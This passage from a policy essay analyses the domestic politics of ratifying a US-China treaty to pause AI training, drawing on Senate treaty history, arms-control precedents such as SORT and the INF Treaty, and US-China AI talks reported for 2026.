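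Unlike an ordinary law, a treaty may be possible to revive without another vote. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 approval of the climate convention still counts, so a new president could rejoin the convention without a new vote and be back in the Paris Agreement within 120 days. If the Senate approved a pause treaty, a later Democratic president could probably rejoin it the same way after a Republican had withdrawn. By then, though, developers would have had up to four years to train stronger models.

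### A Democratic cause with a Republican signature

A Democratic president who had campaigned for a pause would be what Kreps, Saunders and Schultz call a dove. Republican senators would suspect her of wanting to stop AI training whether or not China complied, and many would be reluctant to give her a victory. She would need about as many Republican votes as Obama won for New START, which cost American business very little by comparison. That seems unlikely without an AI disaster or an extraordinarily generous offer. An agreement approved by both chambers would be more realistic, though still hard.

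A Republican president would have a much better chance of getting a treaty through the Senate. Trump has called AI risk a hoax and resisted limits that might end the United States' lead, so nobody would think he wanted a pause for its own sake. If he said the danger was real and China would comply, his party's senators would have reason to believe him. Most Democrats would probably vote for the treaty, as they did for SORT even though they thought it was too weak. If all 56 Democrats voted for it, he would need only a quarter of the Republicans.

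In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits how capable AI systems may become, but the talks give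 officials a place to discuss such limits.

A president who is able to make a deal may not want one. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks can renegotiate more effectively after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. That advantage can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries now. Trump might hold out for better terms while AI development continued. He also gave Xi an unusually warm welcome in Washington, and Republicans who already think he is too friendly to China might not see him as a hawk if he signed a treaty.

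If the pause became a Democratic cause, Trump would be less inclined to negotiate such a deal, but Democrats who had spent years demanding a pause could hardly vote against one just because he had negotiated it. The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s gives some reason for hope. It wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The Democratic-led House endorsed a freeze in 1983, and Democrats put one in their 1984 platform. Reagan opposed it and won 49 states that year. Three years later he signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, though he never called it a freeze. Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced him.

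Campaigners would also need Trump to move quickly, because he leaves office in January 2029. SORT took five months to negotiate, partly because it used the inspection system from START, which had taken nine years to negotiate. An AI treaty has no earlier inspection system to use.
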